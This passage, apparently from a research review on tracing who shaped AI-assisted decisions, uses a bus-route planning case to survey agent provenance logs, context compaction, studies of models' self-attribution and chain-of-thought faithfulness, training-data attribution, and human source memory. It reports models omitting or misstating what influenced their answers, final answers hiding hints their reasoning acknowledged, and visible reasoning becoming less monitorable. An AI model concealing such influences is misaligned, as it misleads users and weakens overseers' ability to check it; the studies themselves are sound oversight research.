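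The log also shows that every option came from the assistant. The planner could have made this row more informative by listing their own ideas before asking for the assistant's, but both lists might still have left out the school bus. Horner and Atwood suggest searching the records of similar projects for points designers have overlooked. Another county's log might well mention school buses, though it might have the same gap if that county had asked the same assistant.

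### Tool calls as linked records

Filling in a table by hand is realistic for a few decisions a week. An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, such as opening files, searching databases or running calculations, and nobody watches them all. Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT to record these steps as they happen. A programmer adds a marker to each tool and sends the agent's requests to the language model through a small recording program. The system then works like this:

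1. When the agent runs a tool, the system saves the inputs and outputs and notes which agent ran it.
2. If the tool consults a language model, the recording program saves the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings.
3. The system links the tool run to that exchange with the model, and the resulting decision to the agent.
4. If a later step uses the decision, the system links that step back to it.

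Souza and colleagues demonstrate this with a workflow that imitates one under development for a metal 3D printer. Before the printer adds a layer, a physics model tests possible control decisions and a scoring program rates them. An agent then picks one, based partly on its earlier choices. Because the scores are inputs to the agent's tool, a user can later ask what the agent chose for layer 2, which scored options it had, and what reasoning it gave.

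For the printer, this serves as an automatic log of alternatives, because software generates all the options before the agent chooses. The planner's options, however, first appeared in an answer from the assistant. PROV-AGENT could save that answer, but someone would still have to pick out the four options and notice that one had been dismissed.

Many agent runs leave only a chronological log. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the links between steps afterwards. If one tool call saves a file, such as `passengers.csv`, and a later call opens it, AgentTrails draws a definite link. If the later call only contains a value or term that appeared earlier, the link is a candidate. A language model may then suggest changes to the resulting graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to existing items and are consistent with the order of events. Definite, candidate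 and model-suggested links stay distinguishable, so a reader can treat the inferred ones with more caution.

Wu and colleagues have marked the correct links by hand in 10 logs, 234 links in all, but haven't finished the full evaluation. They also haven't tested the system on very long runs, where people would probably need it most.

AgentTrails can also combine several runs of the same task in one graph, which shows steps that appear in only some of them. A planner could do something similar by asking for options in several separate sessions and comparing the lists, one of which might include the school bus.

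In *Workflow as Knowledge*, Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti (2026) propose records that come closer to the six fields. One type holds the options, arguments and decision from a deliberation. Another preserves the material visible when someone made a judgement, which corresponds to "evidence seen". The model is conceptual, and nobody has yet built or tested it. Quinto and colleagues also note that keeping such records does not guarantee accurate attribution.

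### When a summary replaces the session

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. In long sessions, many agent systems make room through compaction, in which a model summarizes the earlier messages and the system replaces them with the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long agent runs that often happens well before the context is full. After compaction, the agent works from the summary as if it were the history itself.

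What survives in a summary depends partly on the instructions for writing it. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) calls for a concise summary of progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data, but has no item for rejected options. The system then removes the earlier exchanges, except for the original task and the latest step. A different prompt, reproduced in *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026), requests the rationale behind past actions and an account of how earlier steps influenced later ones. Neither prompt specifically requests a record of who proposed what.

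In the bus-route case, a summary might read: "Comparing three options by cost per passenger. Next step: collect cost figures." This would be accurate and would let the work continue, but it omits the merger and makes the assistant's suggested criterion look like part of the assignment. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what stays depends on what the summarising model treats as important, and that nobody can detect its errors from the summary alone. *You don't need long context* (2026) explains that even more information is lost if the system later summarises the summary.

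During one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), mismatched settings caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Working summaries can also cause problems. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents with a summary more often carried on when they should have stopped. Its experiments could not fully separate the effects of missing information, distorted information and poor use of what remained.

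Losing past reasoning may not harm an agent's work on its task. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), a method that compressed agents' earlier reasoning raised their average score slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, while the agents processed about a quarter less input. An agent can finish the bus-route report without any record of why the merger was dropped, so developers who judge a system by completed tasks have little reason to preserve the information that provenance depends on.

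The loss need not be permanent, because a system can store the full history for the model to consult. *You don't need long context* distinguishes what the model must have in its context from what it can look up when needed. The planner could also keep the alternatives log in a separate file, which compaction would not affect.

### The burden of reading

A complete history is not always the best thing to hand to a colleague. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies* (Block, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2022), 36 students, most with little experience of data analysis, took over a fictional intelligence investigation with 103 documents and 30 minutes to work. Everyone received a note from an earlier analyst, whose conclusion was only partly correct. One group of 12 had just the note. The second group also had a coverage view, which showed how much the analyst had read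 about each country. The third had the note and a history view, which showed the analyst's searches and highlighted passages in order.

The students with the history view opened a median of 28.5 documents, compared with 41.5 for those with only the note. A significantly smaller share of the documents they opened were ones the earlier analyst had not read. Block and colleagues concluded that the history took longer to understand, and many who used it felt overwhelmed. Most of them also expressed low confidence in their answers. Confidence differed across the three groups, but follow-up tests could not establish which groups differed. The researchers found no systematic differences in the quality of the written conclusions, which varied a lot from person to person.

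The study had 12 novices per group and half an hour of work, so it is weak evidence about experienced officials. Still, it raises the possibility that sharing a full log narrows what the reader considers. A county official who follows the planner's 21 days step by step may mainly check what the planner and the assistant checked. A one-page list of the options considered, with a note of what nobody checked, might make it easier for the official to think of the school bus.

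*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system meant to make reasoning easier to inspect while the user is still deciding. The system breaks an AI's reasoning into editable parts, such as assumptions and points of view, and links claims to evidence in a document the user supplies. It then builds a table of options and criteria, and the user can weight each criterion from 1 to 10. Finally, it writes a short summary with links back to the evidence.

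The weights would have helped the planner see that the recommendation depends on a choice about what matters. Suppose the vans score 1 on cost and 0 on the number of people carried, and the bus scores the reverse. If cost has a weight of 8 and people carried a weight of 3, the vans win by 8 to 3. If the weights are swapped, the bus wins by the same margin. The planner would see this only if people carried were in the table as a criterion. Criticality generates the criteria from earlier steps in its reasoning, so a criterion that never came up would have no weight to adjust.

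Criticality also switches a claim off by default if the document contradicts it or offers too little support. Claims that are switched off don't feed into the next step, but they stay on screen in faded text, and the user can restore them. That is much better than omitting them silently, although whether a claim has "too little support" depends on which document the user chose.

Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who did not know which tool someone had used gave higher marks to the written reasons produced with Criticality. The group was small, but this is encouraging evidence about the quality of the reasons. It doesn't show whether people could tell afterwards which reasons were their own.

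Scores could be even quicker to read. The LLMography prototype uses an OpenAI model to rate a conversation out of 100. Bousmah tried it on the 19 engineering students' conversations, and the average ratings were 86.8 for human direction, 72.8 for how well someone could audit the conversation, and 77.1 for how well they could trace the final output back to it. Bousmah did not compare these ratings with independent human ones, so their accuracy is unknown.

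Some individual results are hard to make sense of. The three conversations with only one turn scored 0, 90 and 100 for traceability. The one that scored 0 also scored 10 for auditability and 100 for human direction. The system labelled it as minimal AI assistance, even though it has a label for "insufficient traceability".

Even an accurate score for human direction could mislead in the bus-route case. A model that read only the day-15 conversation would probably rate the planner's direction very highly, because the assistant's suggestions are all in earlier sessions.

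## Whether the assistant can say what shaped its answer

The assistant's agreement with the planner on day 15 is independent support for vans only if the assistant would have recommended them without hearing the planner's view. Readers can't tell whether it would have from the wording of the reply, because an assistant that followed the planner could write the same paragraph as one that would have picked vans anyway.

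The planner could ask the assistant what shaped its answer. Self-attribution is an AI model's statement of which supplied information its answer depended on, and *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such statements are right. Under its strict standard, a model should credit a piece of information if, and only if, its answer depended on it. A model that credits the planner's information every time fails this standard, because the planner can't tell from its statements when the answer depended on that information and when it didn't.

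### The removal test

Checking such a statement requires some other way of finding out what the answer depended on. Zhou and colleagues take the information away and see whether the answer changes:

1. Ask the model the question together with the piece of information, and record its answer.
2. Withhold that piece, leave everything else as it was, and sample four new answers.
3. Count how many of the four match the answer that the information pointed to.

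If the model gave the suggested answer in step 1, the piece counts as influential when at most one of the four new answers matches that answer, and as non-influential when at least three do. If exactly two match, the test leaves the piece unscored. A suggestion that the model didn't adopt in step 1 also counts as non-influential. Using four new answers is more reliable than using one, because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next.

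For day 15, someone would resend the planner's message without the sentence about vans and ask what the county should do. The answers in this table are invented.

| Four answers without the planner's view | Label | What it means for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer buses; keep the timetable; fewer buses; vans | Influential | The assistant followed the planner, so its agreement adds no evidence |
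| Vans; vans; fewer buses; vans | Non-influential | The assistant would probably have recommended vans anyway |
| Vans; fewer buses; vans; keep the timetable | Unscored | The assistant's own answer is too unstable for a verdict |

Even a non-influential result is weaker support than it looks, because the answer may still depend on something the test didn't remove. Suppose the planner's message also listed the costs per passenger, 6 euros for vans and 10 for the alternative, and asked which option was cheapest by that measure. The assistant would probably choose vans in all four new answers, and the test would correctly show that the planner's opinion had made no difference. But the answer would still depend on the criterion, which the assistant had proposed on day 1. To test for that, the planner would have to notice that the criterion could also be withheld, and then withhold it.

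Another run of the same model may also favour vans for the same reasons as on day 3, whatever the planner's message contains.

### Results for eleven models

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions. About half were trivia, and the rest invited common misconceptions. They asked each question twice, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. They prompted the models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON" that named any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

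A model makes an omission error when it leaves out information that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when it credits information that did not. Balanced accuracy accounts for both errors by averaging the share of influential pieces that the model credits and the share of non-influential pieces that it leaves out. A model that always writes "none" gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing at random.

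| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
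| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |

Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 credited many more, but also credited many that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini's score is 0.53, the average of 71% and 35%, so its frequent acknowledgements carry almost no information. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, among the newest models in the test, did no better than GPT-5.

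Disclosures of the influence were also rare elsewhere in the models' replies. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of full responses with nothing credited in the last line, and found a disclosure in at most 3% of the cases where the suggestion had influenced the answer. Some replies mentioned the suggestion but gave no sign that the answer depended on it.

User suggestions seldom influenced the models' answers. Depending on the model, a wrong suggestion was influential for 0.6% to 5.9% of the trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of the misconception questions, so "none" was usually true. But these questions have a single short answer, which a model may already know. A decision about a bus route has no such answer, and the planner's stated view could plausibly have more influence there, though the study doesn't test this.

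A model's accuracy about one kind of source also did not reliably predict its accuracy about another. Eight of the models received some questions with a supposed answer key in the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer and made no false attributions, but it credited users' suggestions in only 8% of the cases where they influenced its answer. GPT-5 never credited the key, though the key influenced its answers only eight times.

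Wording the request more carefully didn't help much. Zhou and colleagues told three smaller open models to name information only if their answer would have been different without it. The instruction changed how often the models gave credit more than how accurately. On every question set, Qwen3-14B then credited at least 78% of the suggestions that had influenced its answer, but also 44% to 46% of those that hadn't.

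### Training a model to give credit

Since asking doesn't work well, Zhou and colleagues tried training. Their method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to produce its own correct answers, so nobody has to label the examples by hand:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a suggestion or some other information, and ends with a "RELIED ON" line.
2. The removal test determines whether the information was influential.
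3. A program rewrites only the last line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the new line reads "RELIED ON: none".
4. The researchers train the model further on these corrected responses.

The training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-8B omitted every influential suggestion in a test of 105 questions and had a balanced accuracy of 0.49. After training, its balanced accuracy was 0.86, with omission and false attribution rates of 14% each. On the larger set used for the eleven commercial models, it scored 0.79, well above the best of them, though those models were given only an instruction and not the training.

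A program could earn part of a score like this just by attributing an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match. It would often be right, because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed it. But it would not help the planner on day 15, who can already see that the assistant agrees. Because of this shortcut, Zhou and colleagues also computed a score using only the answers that agreed with the user. On these, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77. This result is the closest to the planner's situation, and it leaves a lot of room for error.

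The trained model was wrong about whether information in the prompt had influenced its answer in 339 of 2,121 responses, or about one in six, across suggestions and five other types of information. One question asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, and the user suggested 32. The model answered 32, credited the user, and said it wouldn't have given this answer otherwise, but it had answered 32 all four times without the suggestion. On another question, the model accepted a user's wrong suggestion that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. It wrote "none" when reporting what had influenced its answer, although it had answered Bobby Ewing all four times without the suggestion.

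The model erred more often when its own answers varied. When an answer agreed with information that had not influenced it, the model falsely credited that information in 16% of cases if all four test answers had matched, and in 40% if only three had. A close decision between vans and buses would probably be in the second group.

The training also only partly carried over to other sources. The trained model omitted 72% of influential system-prompt notes, a type of source not included in its training. When two sources conflicted and the influential one was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. That would be a problem for a planner who pastes a second assistant's advice into the conversation next to their own opinion. A version trained only on user suggestions was worse at crediting tool outputs than the untrained model.

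A correct "RELIED ON" line doesn't necessarily mean that the model can observe its own workings, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does. One of their checks suggests that much of the success comes from recognising which questions the model is likely to know. For answers that had adopted a suggestion, they built a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer. Given one case where the suggestion was influential and one where it wasn't, the classifier picked the influential one about 78% of the time. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 87%, so the statement does contain some extra information.

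An accurate guess may be as good for a user as self-observation. The greater danger is that people will read "none" as proof. Zhou and colleagues warn about this and have not yet tested what users do with the statements.

### Visible reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. If the assistant's reasoning on day 15 included "the planner prefers vans, so I'll recommend vans", nobody would need a removal test to tell that the planner's preference shaped the recommendation.

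Since at least 2023, researchers have checked whether a model's written reasoning includes what shaped its answer. That year, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts could change models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the question and looking for cases where the answer changes but the reasoning never mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same kind of omission in models trained to reason at length.

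Later work found a further gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of reasoning texts and 5.3% of answers. The exact rates depend on the scoring method, since two automatic methods put the overall share of faithful reasoning at 69.7% and 82.6%, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 90 points. A user who reads only the answer would miss nearly all of these acknowledgements.

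Zhou and colleagues tried to close the gap by training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence more reliably in its reasoning. They added a sentence to the start of the reasoning in its training examples, noting that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the final answer.

The training may have been teaching the model to write "none", because the training examples still ended with the model's original last line, which usually read "RELIED ON: none" for influential suggestions. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment without training on that line. The model then acknowledged 77% of influential suggestions in its reasoning, but credited none of the 52 in the test in its last line. It had apparently learned to write a certain sentence in its reasoning, and nothing in the training connected that sentence to the last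 line. CREDIT had the reverse problem to some extent. After training, the last line contradicted a draft in the model's reasoning in 26% of the responses that contained such a draft.

In work that lasts weeks, how an influence reaches the assistant also matters. By day 15 the planner's preference might be in a notes file or an old email that the assistant opens, and the planner may not mention it in the conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on this kind of case. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model learns which side the user leans towards, either from the user's message or from a tool that returns identical text. The text is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to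 infer it.

Gema and colleagues counted how many of the answers that followed the preference had reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They left out cases where the same model had already taken a position without the cue. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

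Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap on seven of them, but on Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the record for user messages got worse. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference to the gap.

This is a problem for the written records that a careful planner would keep. An assistant that opens the alternatives log on day 15 can see that the merger is no longer an option and that cost per passenger is the current criterion. If it behaves like these models, it may follow both without saying so in its reasoning. However, Gema and colleagues counted recorded decisions, which they point out is different from showing that the answer depended on the cue.

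The newest evidence suggests that as models improve, their visible reasoning will become a less complete record of what shaped their answers. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Base models that are better at predicting text can solve more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models produced. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, but an increase in either suggests that the reader will learn less.

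The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than it had expected. The institute is concerned with catching harmful actions, which is more urgent than tracing the origin of a bus recommendation, but the planner would still be relying on the same text.

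Some evidence suggests that developers could counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage helped three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also models without that problem. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without including everything the answer depended on. For example, a full cost comparison would let a reader predict that vans will be chosen, but it could still omit that the planner had asked for vans.

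### Citing a source and depending on it

The citations that assistants often attach to their answers may not show where those answers came from, though a reader might assume they do. If the assistant recommends on-demand vans and cites a report on their use in another county, a reader can check whether the report supports the claim, but not whether the assistant would have recommended vans without it. If the recommendation depended on the planner's opinion, the assistant probably won't cite that opinion, because it is not evidence about vans.

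Most tests of AI citations check only whether the source supports the claim, and a model can do well on them by citing many sources. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the answer depended on the source, using science questions that came with a passage arguing for a particular answer. Before CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it influenced the answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it made no difference. After training, it credited 86% to 92% of the influential passages and 21% to 38% of the others.

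Software can also measure how much an answer depends on the supplied material without asking the model. ContextCite, a method Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes parts of the material and measures the effect on the response. This technique, called ablation, uses the same idea as the removal test. It could show that an answer depended on an uncited paragraph in a long document.

For a single opinion, the planner can do something similar by hand. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra answer without the suggestion gave nearly the same labels as four, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is slightly inflated because the extra answer was one of the four. So on day 15 the planner could open a fresh session, describe the case without mentioning any preference, and ask for a recommendation. That would probably be more reliable than any statement the assistant could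 currently make about itself.

Testing information by removing it gets harder as the work gets longer. Each piece needs its own reruns, so at four per piece, two pieces require eight extra answers. Some pieces matter only in combination, and finding them means removing them together. Zhou and colleagues also point out that some inputs are hard to remove without changing the task, such as the conversation history or a tool result in the middle of an agent's run. If an agent opened the passenger counts on day 5 and chose its next ten steps accordingly, deleting the counts from the record doesn't show what it would have done without them, so someone would have to run it again from day 5.

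### How far an idea can be traced to training data

If the assistant would have recommended vans without any prompting from the planner, the recommendation must come partly from what the model learned in training. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the problem of tracing an output to training data from that of tracing it to material supplied in a conversation. Tracing it to training data is harder because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, the major developers keep that data secret and a model's parameters contain no links back to the texts that shaped them.

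Where a model's training data is open, software can search it for text that matches the model's output. *OLMoTrace*, a tool by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), does this across trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool starts from each word of the output and looks for the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data, then discards any match that is part of a longer one.

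Exact matching, like edit records, fails once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. In longer snippets, each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. The idea of judging a bus route by its cost per passenger has no fixed wording to match.

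Other methods try to measure dependence directly by estimating how a model's output would change if a particular training example were removed or counted for less. Retraining a large model for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers use approximations. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model slightly to make a text it generated more likely or less likely, then check which training examples it now predicts better or worse. Their method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the underlying question "a fundamental open problem".

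Redundant documents make these estimates less accurate, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). If thousands of planning documents use cost per passenger, removing any one of them would hardly change what the assistant suggests, even though the suggestion depends on them collectively. There may then be no single influential document to find.

Tracing works better at a coarser level. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to tag responses with the dataset behind them, and the tags were right about 96% of the time on average across five datasets. This helps a developer who wants to know which dataset led a model to write insecure code. The planner would learn from such a tag only that the criterion came from a collection of transport documents, not which document or whose argument it came from.

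## What users remember about which ideas were theirs

If a county official asks on day 21 whose idea the vans were, the planner will probably answer from memory rather than search three weeks of transcripts. That answer depends on source memory, which is memory of where an idea or text came from. The planner can remember the proposal well and still be wrong about who made it.

### How people infer the source of a memory

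The leading account of such mistakes is the source monitoring framework, which the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. Its starting point, as *Monitoring what is real* explains, is that memories have no labels showing where they came from, so people infer the source from the qualities of the memory. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

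Memories of one's own thoughts tend to contain more traces of mental effort and fewer perceptual details than memories of outside events, according to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*. People therefore tend to feel that an idea is their own when they remember working on it. When the traces of effort and perceptual details are too weak to identify the source, people fall back on familiarity, fluency (how easily something comes to mind) and plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

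By day 21, all of these cues could mislead the planner. Their memory of how the assistant's list looked on day 3 has probably faded, while the hours they spent thinking about vans are recent. A trained transport planner would also find it quite plausible that they had thought of cost per passenger themselves.

### The original experiments on unconscious plagiarism

Psychologists call mistaking someone else's idea for one's own unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first laboratory study of it in 1989. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a description of the study by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. Each then tried to recall only their own examples, and then to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. In the recall task, 75% of the students included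 at least one example that wasn't theirs, and in the final task, 70% repeated at least one old example as new.

These percentages count everyone who made at least one mistake, so the error rate per answer was much lower. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) gives a rate of 9% for the new examples. Brown and Murphy also required a fixed number of answers, which may have led some students to guess.

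People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The task was different, so the computer may not be the reason for the difference, but knowing that the partner was a machine didn't prevent the error.

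Similarity between the contributions seems to matter more. Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, found that people claimed more of a partner's solutions as their own when the two were harder to tell apart. A chatbot's suggestions are likely to be hard to tell apart from the user's ideas because they answer the user's own question, often in the user's own terms.

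People also misremember their own ideas as someone else's. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) had pairs of participants take turns naming members of categories such as fruit and sports. Of the answers they recalled a day later, participants gave 13.6% of their own as their partner's and 9.0% of their partner's as their own, calculated from group averages. After a week, the figures were 27.3% and 24.3%. Forgetting alone therefore produces errors in both directions, so something else has to happen before people mostly err in their own favour.

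### Improving someone else's idea

Working on someone else's idea appears to make people more likely to remember it as their own. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) asked groups to think of ideas. Participants then imagined and rated some of the ideas, thought of improvements to others, and only heard others again. A week later they tried to recall which ideas had been their own. Imagining and improving helped correct recall equally, but only improving made people claim more of other people's ideas. Offering money for avoiding the mistake didn't remove the effect, and Elliman reports that no participant earned the reward.

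In the second experiment of *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students suggested ways to improve their course, their university and their city. Each then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas. When they later listed their own ideas, they included on average 1.59 of the 12 ideas from other people that they had improved, compared with 0.62 of the 12 they had not worked on. They remembered only about 2.3 of their own four ideas from the improved set, so around two in five of the improved ideas they listed as their own had come from someone else.

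Students who improved ideas for use by someone over 65 later claimed just as many as students who improved them for their own use. This counts against the researchers' suspicion that people claim improved ideas because they have adapted them to their own lives. Earlier experiments had ruled out the extra detail and apparent quality of improved ideas as causes. Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one, so people later mistake the memory of improving an idea for a memory of coming up with it.

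Rewording an idea may be enough to make people think it was already theirs. Elliman describes a 1988 study by Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann in which people translated or summarised unfamiliar ideas, and some then claimed to have known them already. The effect was thought to be stronger the newer the idea's form seemed to the person who had reworked it, so it would be strong after a thorough rewrite like the planner's.

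### The experiment of Zindulka and colleagues

Whether the same happens with a chatbot was unknown until Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested it in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. The 184 participants lived in the United States or Britain, and most used AI tools at least several times a week. The experiment went like this:

1. Each participant read eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas for each, in one to three keywords per idea. A chatbot was available for every other problem.
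2. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again with the chatbot available every other time. This produced all four combinations of AI and no AI for the idea and the sentence.
3. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 distractors, which were sentences they had never seen.
4. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on that solution. If so, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

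Fewer than 10% of participants guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of the first, so hardly anyone is likely to have kept notes. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Participants had only two possible answers, so the column for ideas they called their own can be calculated from the column before it.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Called the idea their own | Correct about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source |
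|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | No AI | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| No AI | With AI | 64.0% | 36.0% called it AI-supported, 64.0% their own | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The second row is the planner's situation, where the AI supplied the idea and the person put it into words. Participants identified the source correctly 37.7% of the time, when guessing at random would have given 50%. Forgetting alone can't explain a score below chance, because someone who has forgotten the source and guesses without bias is right half the time. In this condition, people tended to credit themselves, and claimed as their own more than six in ten of the AI's ideas they recognised.

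### Memory, guessing and the sentence as a clue

Zindulka and colleagues also used a multinomial model, which separates real memory of a source from guessing. It estimates that participants who recognised a solution remembered the source of its idea 39% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 43% of those guesses were "AI". For an idea that came from the AI, the chance of a correct answer is therefore:

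```
remembered + (forgotten × guessed "AI")
   0.39    + (  0.61    ×     0.43    )  =  0.65
```

This roughly matches the 58.5% average of the two rows with AI-supported ideas, but it is far from 37.7%. Even people with no memory of the source would have been right 43% of the time at that rate of guessing. The margins of error on 43% and 37.7% overlap slightly, but participants presumably remembered some of the sources, which makes the gap larger. The general lean towards "my own idea" is too weak to explain the result.

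The model uses one guessing rate for all four conditions, but the table suggests that the rate depended on who wrote the sentence. In the two mixed conditions, participants called the idea their own 62.3% of the time when it came from the AI and 64.0% of the time when it was theirs. To someone who knew only that the work was mixed, a participant's answer would be almost no help in telling who had the idea.

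A rough calculation shows how large the difference in guessing could be. If people remember the source of AI ideas and of their own equally well, the table implies that participants who had written the sentence themselves remembered the idea's source about 30% of the time and guessed "AI" in 11% of the remaining cases. When the AI had written the sentence, they remembered the source about 43% of the time and guessed "AI" in 63% of the remaining cases. Zindulka and colleagues did not fit their model this way, and the assumption of equal memory is doubtful because people usually remember their own ideas better. However, they report that a joint model of both answers failed to reproduce how strongly answers about an idea were associated with answers about its sentence, which fits this reading.

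The sentence could have had this effect in two ways. Participants may have recognised their own writing during the test and inferred that the idea was theirs too. Or the mental effort of writing the sentence may have left traces that they later mistook for traces of having the idea, as in the improvement experiments. The test showed the sentences but not the original keywords, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Both could apply to the planner on day 21, who has worked on the case for weeks and is now looking at a report in their own prose.

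### Sentences and confidence

People remembered who wrote a sentence better than who came up with an idea. Accuracy for sentences was at least 79% in every condition, and real source memory was estimated at 62% for sentences and 39% for ideas with a multinomial model. When participants had forgotten who wrote a sentence, they guessed the AI 60% of the time. Part of the advantage may come from having the sentence on the screen, since 58.2% of participants said that style, such as tone or British spelling, could help them decide. So the planner would probably be right about having written the report, and that true memory could make the false memory about the idea more convincing.

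Participants showed little sign of noticing the problem. Between the first and second rows of the table, their accuracy fell by more than half, but their confidence fell only from 85.2 to 80.0. When no AI was involved, people were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about ideas than in wrong ones. When the idea came from the AI and they wrote the sentence themselves, the difference was under one point and could easily be chance. In a separate analysis of that condition, people had a very weak tendency to be more confident when they were wrong.

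At the end, participants also estimated their overall scores, and they were only mildly overconfident. Their estimates averaged 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. But people who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than the others. The official who asked whose idea the vans were should therefore give very little weight to the planner's certainty.

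### From a one-week test to weeks of work

The experiment differs from the bus-route case in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

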